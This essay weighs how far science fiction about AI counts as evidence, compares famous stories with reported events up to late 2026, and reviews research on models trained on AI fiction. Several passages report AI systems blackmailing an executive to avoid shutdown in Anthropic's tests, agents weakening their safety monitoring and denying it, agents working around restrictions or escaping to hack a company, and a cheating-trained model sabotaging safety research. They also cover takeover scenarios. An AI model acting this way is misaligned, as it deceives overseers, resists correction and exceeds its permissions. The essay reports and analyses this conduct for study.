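In the 1890s H. G. Wells complained that if a writer put a sober probability into a tale, every reviewer in London would call it "utterly impossible". Such reviewers treated an event's appearance in fiction as evidence against it, which is the opposite of the mistake Yudkowsky describes. If film-makers would have told stories about machine takeovers whether or not one was coming, the stories aren't evidence for or against a takeover. Writers have imagined so many futures that almost any big change will resemble one of them, as the 1969 Moon landing did.

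Eden found that critics of superintelligence often attack the plots of films instead of the arguments that researchers make. Some have attributed those plots to writers who had taken care to reject them. Refuting a film's plot does not refute the researchers' arguments, just as finding errors in the physics of *Armageddon* does not disprove the danger from asteroids. The Budapest students who placed film-like disasters centuries ahead may have made a milder version of the same mistake, if they chose those dates only because the disasters reminded them of films.

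Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues that the fear of superintelligent machines comes from novels and not from science, and that this is a reason to doubt it. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". I. J. Good, who worked with Turing during the Second World War, wrote in the 1960s that it was "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". But Butler said that the debate about machines in his novel was an example of a "specious misuse of analogy". Heffernan believes that Turing took a joke literally and that the AI industry has repeated his error ever since.

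Both men knew the stories and used them, as she says, but people can get a true idea from anywhere. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the ring structure of benzene from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and other chemists accepted it because it explained their results. A fair test is to see what is left of each argument without the story. Without *Erewhon*, Turing still has an argument, though a thin one, that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Good's argument loses nothing, because it depends on the claim that designing machines is intellectual work, which people can check against what AI systems do.

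If someone is sure that an AI will hate people, and their only reason is that Skynet did, the prediction fails this test and we should ignore it. It is also fair to suspect a forecast with features that suit a screenwriter, such as a single villain or an exact hour of awakening.

Fiction can also make warnings less informative. Suppose, in another made-up example, that we give a danger a 10% chance of being real, and that an expert has an 80% chance of warning about it if it is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. A warning would then raise our estimate from 10% to 47%. If famous films about the danger raised the chance of a false alarm from 10% to 40%, the same warning would raise our estimate only to 18%.

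We should trust a warning less if films could have prompted it, but it should still raise our estimate of the danger. It would lower that estimate only if experts were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. In practice, we can learn more by asking the experts for their reasons than by counting their warnings.

Heffernan also suggests that people in the AI industry fear rogue machines because they can't face the environmental damage their industry does. Even if she is right about their psychology, that isn't evidence about whether the machines are safe.

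### How small a chance deserves attention

An 18% chance of a catastrophe would be plenty to worry about. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. For example, suppose an inquiry costs $10 million and would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The inquiry is worth its price if the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 100,000. If the inquiry had only a 1% chance of preventing the disaster, the threshold would be 1 in 1,000.

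Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, illustrates the principle with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, and they argued for a delay the night before the launch. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, found that NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

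Price suggests that the highest acceptable risk for a danger that threatens everyone might be about the same as the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at 1 in 10 million. Even that risk means an average of 800 deaths if eight billion lives are at stake. He criticises the 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Its editors would have needed to be almost certain that the danger wasn't real to set it aside, and he thinks they could not have had the expertise for that. Sounding like a film can't bring a danger's probability below 1 in 10 million.

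The usual reply is that this principle proves too much, because if tiny probabilities always counted, nobody could launch anything. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you with an enormous sum. However little you trust him, he can name a sum so large that handing over the wallet looks like a good bet. A novelist could do much the same by inventing a machine that might destroy the galaxy and demanding that governments prepare for it.

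Price accepts that this is a reasonable point, but answers that we should rely on experts to judge which dangers are credible, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, for example, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. This is a good answer for AI, but it makes the size of the catastrophe less important to his argument, because a 10% chance is high enough to take seriously without setting an especially low bar.

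The principle is also more convincing as a reason to study a danger than as a reason to act on it. Study takes few resources, but a permanent ban on superintelligence could prevent the medical advances that Dario Amodei predicts, and enforcing it might give governments dangerous powers. Those harms could be enormous too, so the same low bar should apply to them. Price's argument shows that dismissing the danger is reckless, but choosing a response requires estimates of the risks of both acting and not acting.

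### Thought experiments and moral rehearsal

Fiction can be useful without being evidence. In *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight*, a reply to Yudkowsky, Wei Dai argues that a story can show readers a possibility they should have considered but hadn't. A perfect reasoner wouldn't need this, but people can't think of everything. They still need some other way to find out how likely the possibility is.

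De Smedt and De Cruz compare speculative fiction to the thought experiments of philosophers, who change one fact about the world and work out what would follow. They think fiction does this better because it has more detail and draws readers in emotionally.

Borstner and Todorović (2025), in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, reply that a story's details distort readers' judgment. A scientist removes everything from an experiment except the factor she wants to study, while a novelist adds characters, symbols and emotional language. Irrelevant details mislead people even in short thought experiments. When researchers ask whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save several, people's answers depend on facts such as the victim's nationality. The order in which philosophers read such cases also affects their answers. Borstner and Todorović recommend extracting the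 thought experiment from the story and testing it separately.

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" contains an argument that holds without the small town, the remorseful inventor or the story's emotional effect. In it, powerful machines must obey people and also keep them from harm, but they can't do both when someone wants to do something dangerous. If protection comes first and nobody can change the rule, people lose the freedom to take any risk. The argument shows that a rule can sound kind and still produce a tyranny, but not that anyone will build such machines.

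Stories can also let people rehearse hard decisions. De Smedt and De Cruz's example is "33", an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica* in which robots called Cylons chase the last human survivors through space and catch up with them every 33 minutes. The leaders suspect the Cylons are tracking a passenger ship, so they destroy it, though 1,345 people may be on board. The chase stops, and 47,973 people survive. Philosophers often ask whether to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five, but De Smedt and De Cruz think readers of such a brief case hardly feel what the choice would be like. The series, by contrast, shows the president keeping on her desk a piece of paper with the ship's name.

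The episode is good practice for making a terrible choice quickly with too little information. But the writers proved the leaders right by ending the chase. Real leaders might have killed all those people for nothing. In the original script, the pilots could see people inside the ship. The television network objected, so the final version shows only ambiguous movement behind the portholes. Viewers might have judged the leaders more harshly if they had seen faces. Borstner and Todorović worry about this kind of influence.

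In *Stable Strategies for Personal Development*, Stoner (2020) argues that stories about future technology can help people examine their values but shouldn't be used to defend policies, because predictions about technology are often wrong. In 1999, for instance, the head of the Human Genome Project predicted that by 2010 a walk-in clinic would be able to detect early heart disease from a patient's genes and prescribe drugs to match.

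Stoner's example is Eileen Gunn's short story about an office worker who has herself genetically altered to be more like an insect so that she can get into management. She gets what she wanted, but readers can see that it is bad for her. Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" can be useful in the same way. Readers can ask themselves whether they would be as content as Susan Calvin is with machines running the world's economy, though the story doesn't help them estimate the chance of that happening. Their answer matters because risk depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is.

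### Fiction as warning

The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson claims that people who read science fiction are better prepared for whatever happens, because they are used to the idea that the future could take many forms. In *Kim Stanley Robinson on the Value of Science Fiction* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel finds this plausible but doubts it is true. He has repeatedly found that ethics professors behave no better than other people of similar background, so he is wary of assuming that reading about something makes people good at it.

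Schwitzgebel's main example is consciousness. Robots in fiction are nearly always conscious, partly because this raises the stakes and partly because it is very hard to portray a machine that acts conscious but isn't. Readers may therefore expect real machines to be conscious for reasons that have nothing to do with the machines. *Science Fiction as a Guide for AI, Personhood, and Moral Consideration* (Backman-Daniels, 2025) uses Asimov's stories and episodes of *Black Mirror* to argue that people should consult science fiction about how to treat AI. Schwitzgebel's point is a problem for this argument because, although stories can help us decide what we would owe to a conscious machine, they are a poor guide to which machines are conscious.

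An anonymous reader replied to Schwitzgebel that most people assume chatbots are not conscious, so a bias in the other direction might make them more open-minded. Schwitzgebel accepted the point but said the benefit would be a lucky accident and might not last, since many young people are becoming attached to AI companions.

*Colossus* is a better warning than most because its lesson doesn't depend on the machine being conscious. The lesson is that nobody should give a machine control of nuclear weapons and then make it impossible to switch off, which is good advice even if the chance of disaster is small. But the novel would mislead readers about what to look for, since its danger comes from one giant computer and its Soviet counterpart. The same anonymous reader pointed out that real AI systems run as huge numbers of copies, most of which exist only briefly, so anyone who learned from the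 novel to ask about the off switch would also have to ask how many there are.

### Hermann on fictional AI as metaphor

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, thinks it is often a mistake to look for literal lessons in it. In HIIG's *Terminator won't save us* (2018), she argues that films about robots are really about people, and make AI almighty or magical because their plots require it. She reads *Ex Machina*, for example, as a story about a woman's emancipation. She worries that viewers who take such films literally will overlook real problems, such as police software that learns from biased records and sends officers after the same groups as before.

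In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, Hermann (2024) adds that machines like Skynet stand for any oppressive system that nobody can challenge. Her best example is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. People run the totalitarian world government in the novel, but an AI called Indra runs it in the 2020 television version. If a writer can replace the rulers with an AI and still tell much the same story, the story probably isn't about AI in particular. A viewer who came away worried about computers would have missed Huxley's point that people may give up their freedom for comfort.

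The same test gives a different result for "With Folded Hands". Human guardians would get tired, disagree with one another or take bribes, and the townspeople might eventually get rid of them. Williamson's plot depends on rulers without these weaknesses, so it is at least partly about machines. Hermann's reading therefore has to be checked story by story.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also don't support her worry about distraction, since readers of catastrophic headlines remained just as concerned about present harms. Her 2018 description of real AI as a technical tool for specific tasks has become much less accurate.

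A story can be both metaphorical and literal. In Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, the authorities prosecute a bank clerk without ever telling him the charge. Hermann imagines a new film of the novel and is sure that a director today would replace the court with an inscrutable AI. The AI would be a metaphor for bureaucracy, but a man the police had stopped because of a program's prediction could reasonably take the film literally.

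## The stories compared with events up to 2026

A viewer who takes a film literally forms expectations about real machines, and by December 2026 enough had happened to check several of those expectations. Checking expectations based on features that recur in many stories is fairer than counting only the stories that came close.

### The waking and the military secret

Stories in which a machine wakes suddenly have not matched events well so far. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the length of task that an AI completes half the time. It calls this length the time horizon. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, with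 the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. This progress is extremely fast, but it includes no single moment like the one in *Terminator 2* when Skynet becomes self-aware, at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997.

The figure is also narrower than it sounds. It measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check.

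Fiction was a better guide to why progress might speed up. Vernor Vinge expected machines to help design better machines, and METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic looking for this effect. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

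Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a much higher figure from informal polls of Anthropic's employees, who said the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. It adds that METR considered this very weak evidence. The two figures may be compatible. Suppose a ten-day project consists of five days of work that AI can speed up and five days of waiting for experiments to finish. If the work goes 12 times as fast, the project still takes almost five and a half days, so the company moves a little less than twice as fast.

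Anthropic had set itself a threshold at the point where AI helps it make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). In August the company said its models had not reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

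People with access to the data therefore disagreed about whether an important threshold had already been crossed. *Terminator 2* is poor preparation for that disagreement, because everyone in it knows exactly when Skynet became self-aware. Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" is much better, because nobody in it can say when the Machines took charge.

Skynet and Colossus also belong to the US military, while the AI of 2026 is mainly a commercial product that more than a billion people use. *Her* got this right by showing superintelligence sold to lonely people. But the thrillers were partly right about secrecy. Anthropic sped up its development with models the public could not use, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October.

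Before METR published its report, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he argued that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about one of the most important facts in the debate.

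### Motives, bodies and numbers

None of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 required a machine that hated people. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) misbehaving by mid-October. ABC News reported two more on 20 October. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

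Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour. Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. In one case, a small model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

One plausible cause is training that rewards an AI for finishing a task or scoring well, which may teach it to treat restrictions as obstacles. Among the famous fictional machines, HAL is the best guide to this problem, because Clarke attributed its murders to conflicting instructions and because it hides what it is doing. Skynet is the worst guide, because someone who had learned from it to look for malice could easily have dismissed the incidents of 2026. An agent that is trying too hard to finish its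 work doesn't seem hostile.

The robot bodies in these stories also misled people, though less than they had in 2020. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, in a proof of concept. Capable robots were coming, but capable software came first. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July needed no bodies. A novel such as *Colossus*, whose villain stays in its building and gives orders, was a more useful guide than any film about robots with metal skeletons.

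About 1,200 agents took part in that attack, so films in which the hero only has to switch off a single machine were a poor guide. Companies also run agents in huge numbers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher's daily use of AI in October was worth $2,400 at list prices, and that use at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000. No single company was in the lead either, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept overtaking each other that autumn. *Her* was again a good guide, since its operating systems talk among themselves and leave together.

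### Jobs, fraud, hacking and companionship

Stories about superintelligence also contain many of the harms that people now call near-term, often in scenes that nobody remembers as predictions.

Čapek's robots (1920) were supposed to abolish work, and Williamson's household machines (1947) did. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), machines take the factory jobs while engineers and managers keep theirs. The damage so far is smaller and has affected different workers. Fortune reported that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Goldman Sachs found the pressure mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. American unemployment was still 4.0% in November.

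Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count misses people who were never hired. Even so, the novels misled readers about who would be affected first, because they were mostly about manual work and gave a graphic designer little reason to worry.

*The Terminator* includes a case of fraud by impersonation. When Sarah Connor phones her mother, the machine answers in her mother's voice and gets her to reveal where she is hiding. In early 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million of the engineering firm Arup's money after a video call in which the other participants, apparently colleagues, were AI fakes. Viewers could have learned more about the need to check who is on a call from the phone scene than from the film's robot skeleton.

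*WarGames* anticipated the computer intrusions reported in 2026, though its hacker is a curious teenager. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and many people suspect AI was involved (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). The British agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but were not a new kind of attack, and that ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them. Films about unstoppable machine hackers could discourage people from taking those precautions.

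*Her* also anticipated AI companions. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though lonely people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so Forster's world of isolated cells is still a long way off. *Her* predicted the attachment well but not the worst harm. Samantha hurts her user by outgrowing him, whereas the cases that alarmed the public involved chatbots that went along with a user's delusions or despair.

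Fiction often described these four harms accurately but was wrong about who would cause them. The machine in the film acts for itself, while in most real cases of fraud and hacking a person uses a machine to steal from someone.

### How AI 2027 was built

A scenario forecast is a story that gives dates for future events and that its writers offer as a prediction or a planning aid. It has characters and a plot, like a novel, but readers can later check whether it was right. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that automates AI research, and superintelligence follows by the end of 2027. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China and misaligned AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months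 and people survive.

The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 readers. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo had written a similar story in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it but notes that it predicted US limits on chip exports to China for mid-2024, though they came in late 2022, and a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

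Lifland explained the compromises on the podcast AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Vague statements are more likely to be true, but nobody can argue with them or plan around them, so the team made the story as plausible as it could at a high level of detail. For example, they thought the exact goals the story gives its AIs had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

He also described a problem with choosing the most likely event at every step. Suppose something dramatic has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who chooses the most likely story for each month will never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. A scenario written this way is therefore less eventful than reality is likely to be. This partly answers the complaint that the story contains too many dramatic turns, though it doesn't show which ones the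 writers should include.

The second ending was also hard to write. The team tried to write one in which people needed a long time to make AI safe and still succeeded. They couldn't find a route through international politics that seemed realistic to them, and they didn't invent one as a novelist would have. Their failure is some evidence that such a route is hard to find, although only five people tried.

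### How AI 2027 fared

Several of the scenario's claims had come due by December 2026:

| Claim | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| AI agents as personal assistants | Launched but little used in 2025 | The same |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annual rate of revenue | $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
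| Leading company's revenue for 2026 | $35 billion | About $33 billion in nine months |
| China starts to nationalise AI research | Mid-2026 | DeepSeek and Moonshot still release their own models |
| AI's effect on the speed of AI research | 1.5 times in early 2026 | Behind at first, about five months ahead by November |

The 2025 results come from Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own predictions, but they published the spreadsheet and admitted an error in a graph they had released with the scenario. The 2026 revenue figure is for Anthropic and is derived from its reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and its growth rates in the two latest quarters.

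In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that its newest model might be able to hack into servers and survive on its own if it escaped. OpenAI's agents actually escaped and hacked a company six months before that date, though nobody has reported that they tried to survive on their own.

The team's forecasts have changed a great deal. At publication, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI but thought it more likely than not to come later. In December 2025, a new model gave central dates of May 2031 for AI that automates programming and July 2034 for superintelligence (Isshiki, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*). By April 2026, Kokotajlo expected automated programming in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). After METR published its findings about Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*)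 now think that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

They deserve credit for changing their minds in public and in both directions. But the same post reports that in August even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of the speed-up they inferred from METR's report below 4%. Either something quite unlikely happened or, more probably, the model was overconfident, so it is hard to put much trust in the exact dates that a repaired version produces three months later.

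Critics had called the scenario fiction from the start. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, which follows a Guardian article of January 2026, reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed the scenario's conclusions as science fiction, and that Vice President JD Vance mentioned the scenario in an interview. Isshiki, who edits a Japanese technology site, at first found the scenario close to fortune-telling but now recommends it as material for a thought experiment.

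The most detailed criticism comes from the science fiction writer Ramez Naam, who argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is much messier than the tests. By his calculation, AI reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, so the original scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI could complete by more than a hundredfold.

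Part of this gap comes from differences in measurement. METR's figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. OpenAI's agents came close to that rate on tasks of two to four hours, completing 46% of them in October, up from 23% in March. METR also times people who are new to a project, who can take up to ten times as long as someone who knows it. Adjusting for both explains much of the difference between METR and OpenAI, but the scenario's curve still doesn't match the data. A hundredfold error is less than seven doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months, so Naam's data might only mean that the scenario happens later. He thinks the error is more than a delay, because the tasks that AI completed reliably inside OpenAI lengthened much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

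Other forecasters did worse than Kokotajlo's team. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. Events moved at about three-quarters of the pace in the Kokotajlo team's scenario, but it was still a better guide to 2026 than the assumption that anything resembling science fiction must be decades away.

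### Sable

In the middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to work overnight on famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Sable works out that it could pursue its own aims better if it were free. It hides this from Galvanic, copies itself out of the company, steals money and recruits people who don't know what they are working for. Later it releases a virus that causes cancer, so that people come to depend on AI for treatments. Eventually it uses up the Earth.

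The two writers worked in the opposite direction from *AI 2027*. They start from a conclusion they consider certain, that people would lose to a superintelligence, and offer Sable as one way it could happen. They compare this to a chess program, which anyone can predict will beat an amateur even though nobody can predict its moves. They therefore give no dates and don't ask readers to believe the details, which makes the story almost impossible to check against real events.

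One detail of the story came true in November 2026, when Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz reports the proof in *AI #196*, along with Anthropic's later use of Claude to shorten the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Nobody has reported that anything escaped during the work. So an AI can be good enough at mathematics to prove the hypothesis, as Sable was trying to do, without then escaping. This counts against reading the story as a timetable. It is weaker evidence against the book's argument, which is about machines far more capable than Claude, and the Hugging Face attack showed that real agents can break out and cooperate.

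Scott Alexander, who had made *AI 2027* readable, complained in a review that Sable's story sounded like needlessly dramatic science fiction. He had a point about persuasion, because a reader who finds Sable's virus silly may also reject the chess comparison, even though the virus is only one of many possible moves. *AI 2027* ran the opposite risk, since its dates made people take it seriously, and when the dates slipped, newspapers reported that the danger had been put off.

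### Strong AI narratives that describe existing systems

Some plots that Bory, Natale and Katzenbach would have called strong AI narratives in 2024 now describe things that have happened. The claims below all give AI humanlike or superhuman faculties, so they are sorted only by whether such a system exists:

| Claim | Does it describe an existing system in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| An AI helps to prove a theorem that defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years | Yes |
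| An AI breaks out of a test and hacks another company | Yes |
| An AI weakens the system that monitors it and denies doing so | Yes, in isolated cases |
| AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it | Yes, under human direction |
| An AI designs its successor without human help | No |
| An AI greatly exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work | No |
| An AI is conscious | Nobody has an agreed test |

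Bory and colleagues wanted public debate to centre on systems that exist. That is still good advice, but by late 2026 following it meant discussing escape and deception, the standard subjects of the films they hoped to move away from.

The fifth row matters most for timing, because Vinge's chain of machines designing better machines would run without people from that point. McCandlish wrote that METR had found that AI still could not make the most important contributions to training by itself, and OpenAI describes people as central to its research.

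### Who still thinks it is distant

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He has also called for a pause until safety research catches up. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the Toronto event that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to control it, according to Forbes Australia. Lifland fears that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*.

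Other researchers were less alarmed by much the same evidence. METR had also asked models to design new tests for AI, a task that requires judgement, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said these failures didn't surprise him. He and Arvind Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because institutions adapt slowly. In January, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, made a similar point about inertia.

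The disagreement is largely about whether an AI that is good at tasks with checkable answers will also be good at other tasks. Developers can train an AI on millions of programming problems because a computer can mark the answers, but nobody can judge a choice of research direction until months later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which fits Kapoor's view. Christiano's side can answer that AI research consists largely of programming and measurable experiments, so it could speed up a great deal before AI learns good judgement. METR saw no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident about that.

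A third group doubts that the question makes sense. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French nonprofit SaferAI, thinks the term AGI was useful when AI could only play chess or Go but has lost its meaning now that systems are fairly general. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects that nobody has a proper scale for AI's ability. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody can say whether going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is the same improvement as going from ten hours to twenty. If Lewis is right, "AI is twice as capable as last year" has no clear meaning.

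Lewis's objection is a good reason to distrust smooth curves that end in superintelligence, but it is weaker against predictions about events. Lifland's team, for instance, asks when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI, and people could recognise that without a scale.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of superintelligence arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he worries that some people now treat this as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has nothing to offer if superintelligence doesn't arrive that year.

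## Experiments on AI models trained on stories about AI

Fiction about AI can matter even if no human reader believes it, because companies train AI models on it. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT learn from enormous collections of text, including novels, film plots and arguments about *The Terminator*, as well as news and science. Some researchers suspect that models learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way.

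### How a model acquires a character

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict how text continues. To do this well with a story, it has to predict what each character would say, whether Hamlet or HAL 9000. In post-training, developers turn this general predictor into an assistant by reinforcing helpful answers and discouraging harmful ones.

*The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), argues that post-training mostly selects and refines a character the model could already imitate. On this theory, someone who talks to Claude is talking to the Assistant, a character in a text the model is writing.

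The theory would explain why a model that Anthropic trained to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Someone who cheats is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so training the Assistant to be a cheat may also make it malicious. When the researchers explicitly asked the model to cheat during training, it no longer expressed a desire for world domination. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who plays a bully in a school play.

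In the same account, Anthropic writes that being an AI comes with "concerning baggage" and gives HAL 9000 and the Terminator as examples. Anthropic is confident that the theory describes an important part of how assistants behave, but doesn't know how complete it is. It expects post-training to keep growing in scale, and leaves open whether this will make future models less like characters from their pretraining text.

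Models can take on habits from descriptions of AI. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model that researchers trained on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

The worrying version of this effect is called self-fulfilling misalignment. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. The misalignment would be self-fulfilling if training on text about AIs that deceive people or resist shutdown made models more likely to do the same.

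### The blackmail tests

The best-known evidence comes from tests that Anthropic ran in 2025 and described in *Agentic misalignment*. A model controls the email system at Summit Bridge, a fictional company, with instructions to serve American interests. It reads that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will shut it down at 5 p.m. and replace it with a system that has different goals. It learns from other emails that Johnson is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 of 100 runs.

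The researchers had deliberately left the model few alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that the chief executive was out of reach. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model misbehaved. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour outside tests, so the 96% figure is not an estimate of how often an AI would blackmail someone in a real office.

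Fifteen other models took the same test. Gemini 2.5 Flash also used blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 80%, and GPT-4o only 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did, although a small addition to its instructions raised its rate to 12%. These models had presumably all learned from much the same stories about AI, so the stories can't explain why their rates differed so much. At most, the stories supplied a pattern that only some models followed.

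### Three possible causes

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude had behaved this way. They considered three explanations:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded this behaviour.
- Training for other abilities had affected Claude's behaviour in ways nobody intended.
- Safety training had left a gap, and in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

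They now think this gap in Claude's safety training was largely responsible. Almost all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, in which Claude could not send emails or use other tools. They suggest that when Claude had an inbox and a deadline, it treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story would.

In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Safety training may have attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, so that other names brought out less well-trained characters. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, and the test doesn't show where the other characters' bad behaviour came from.

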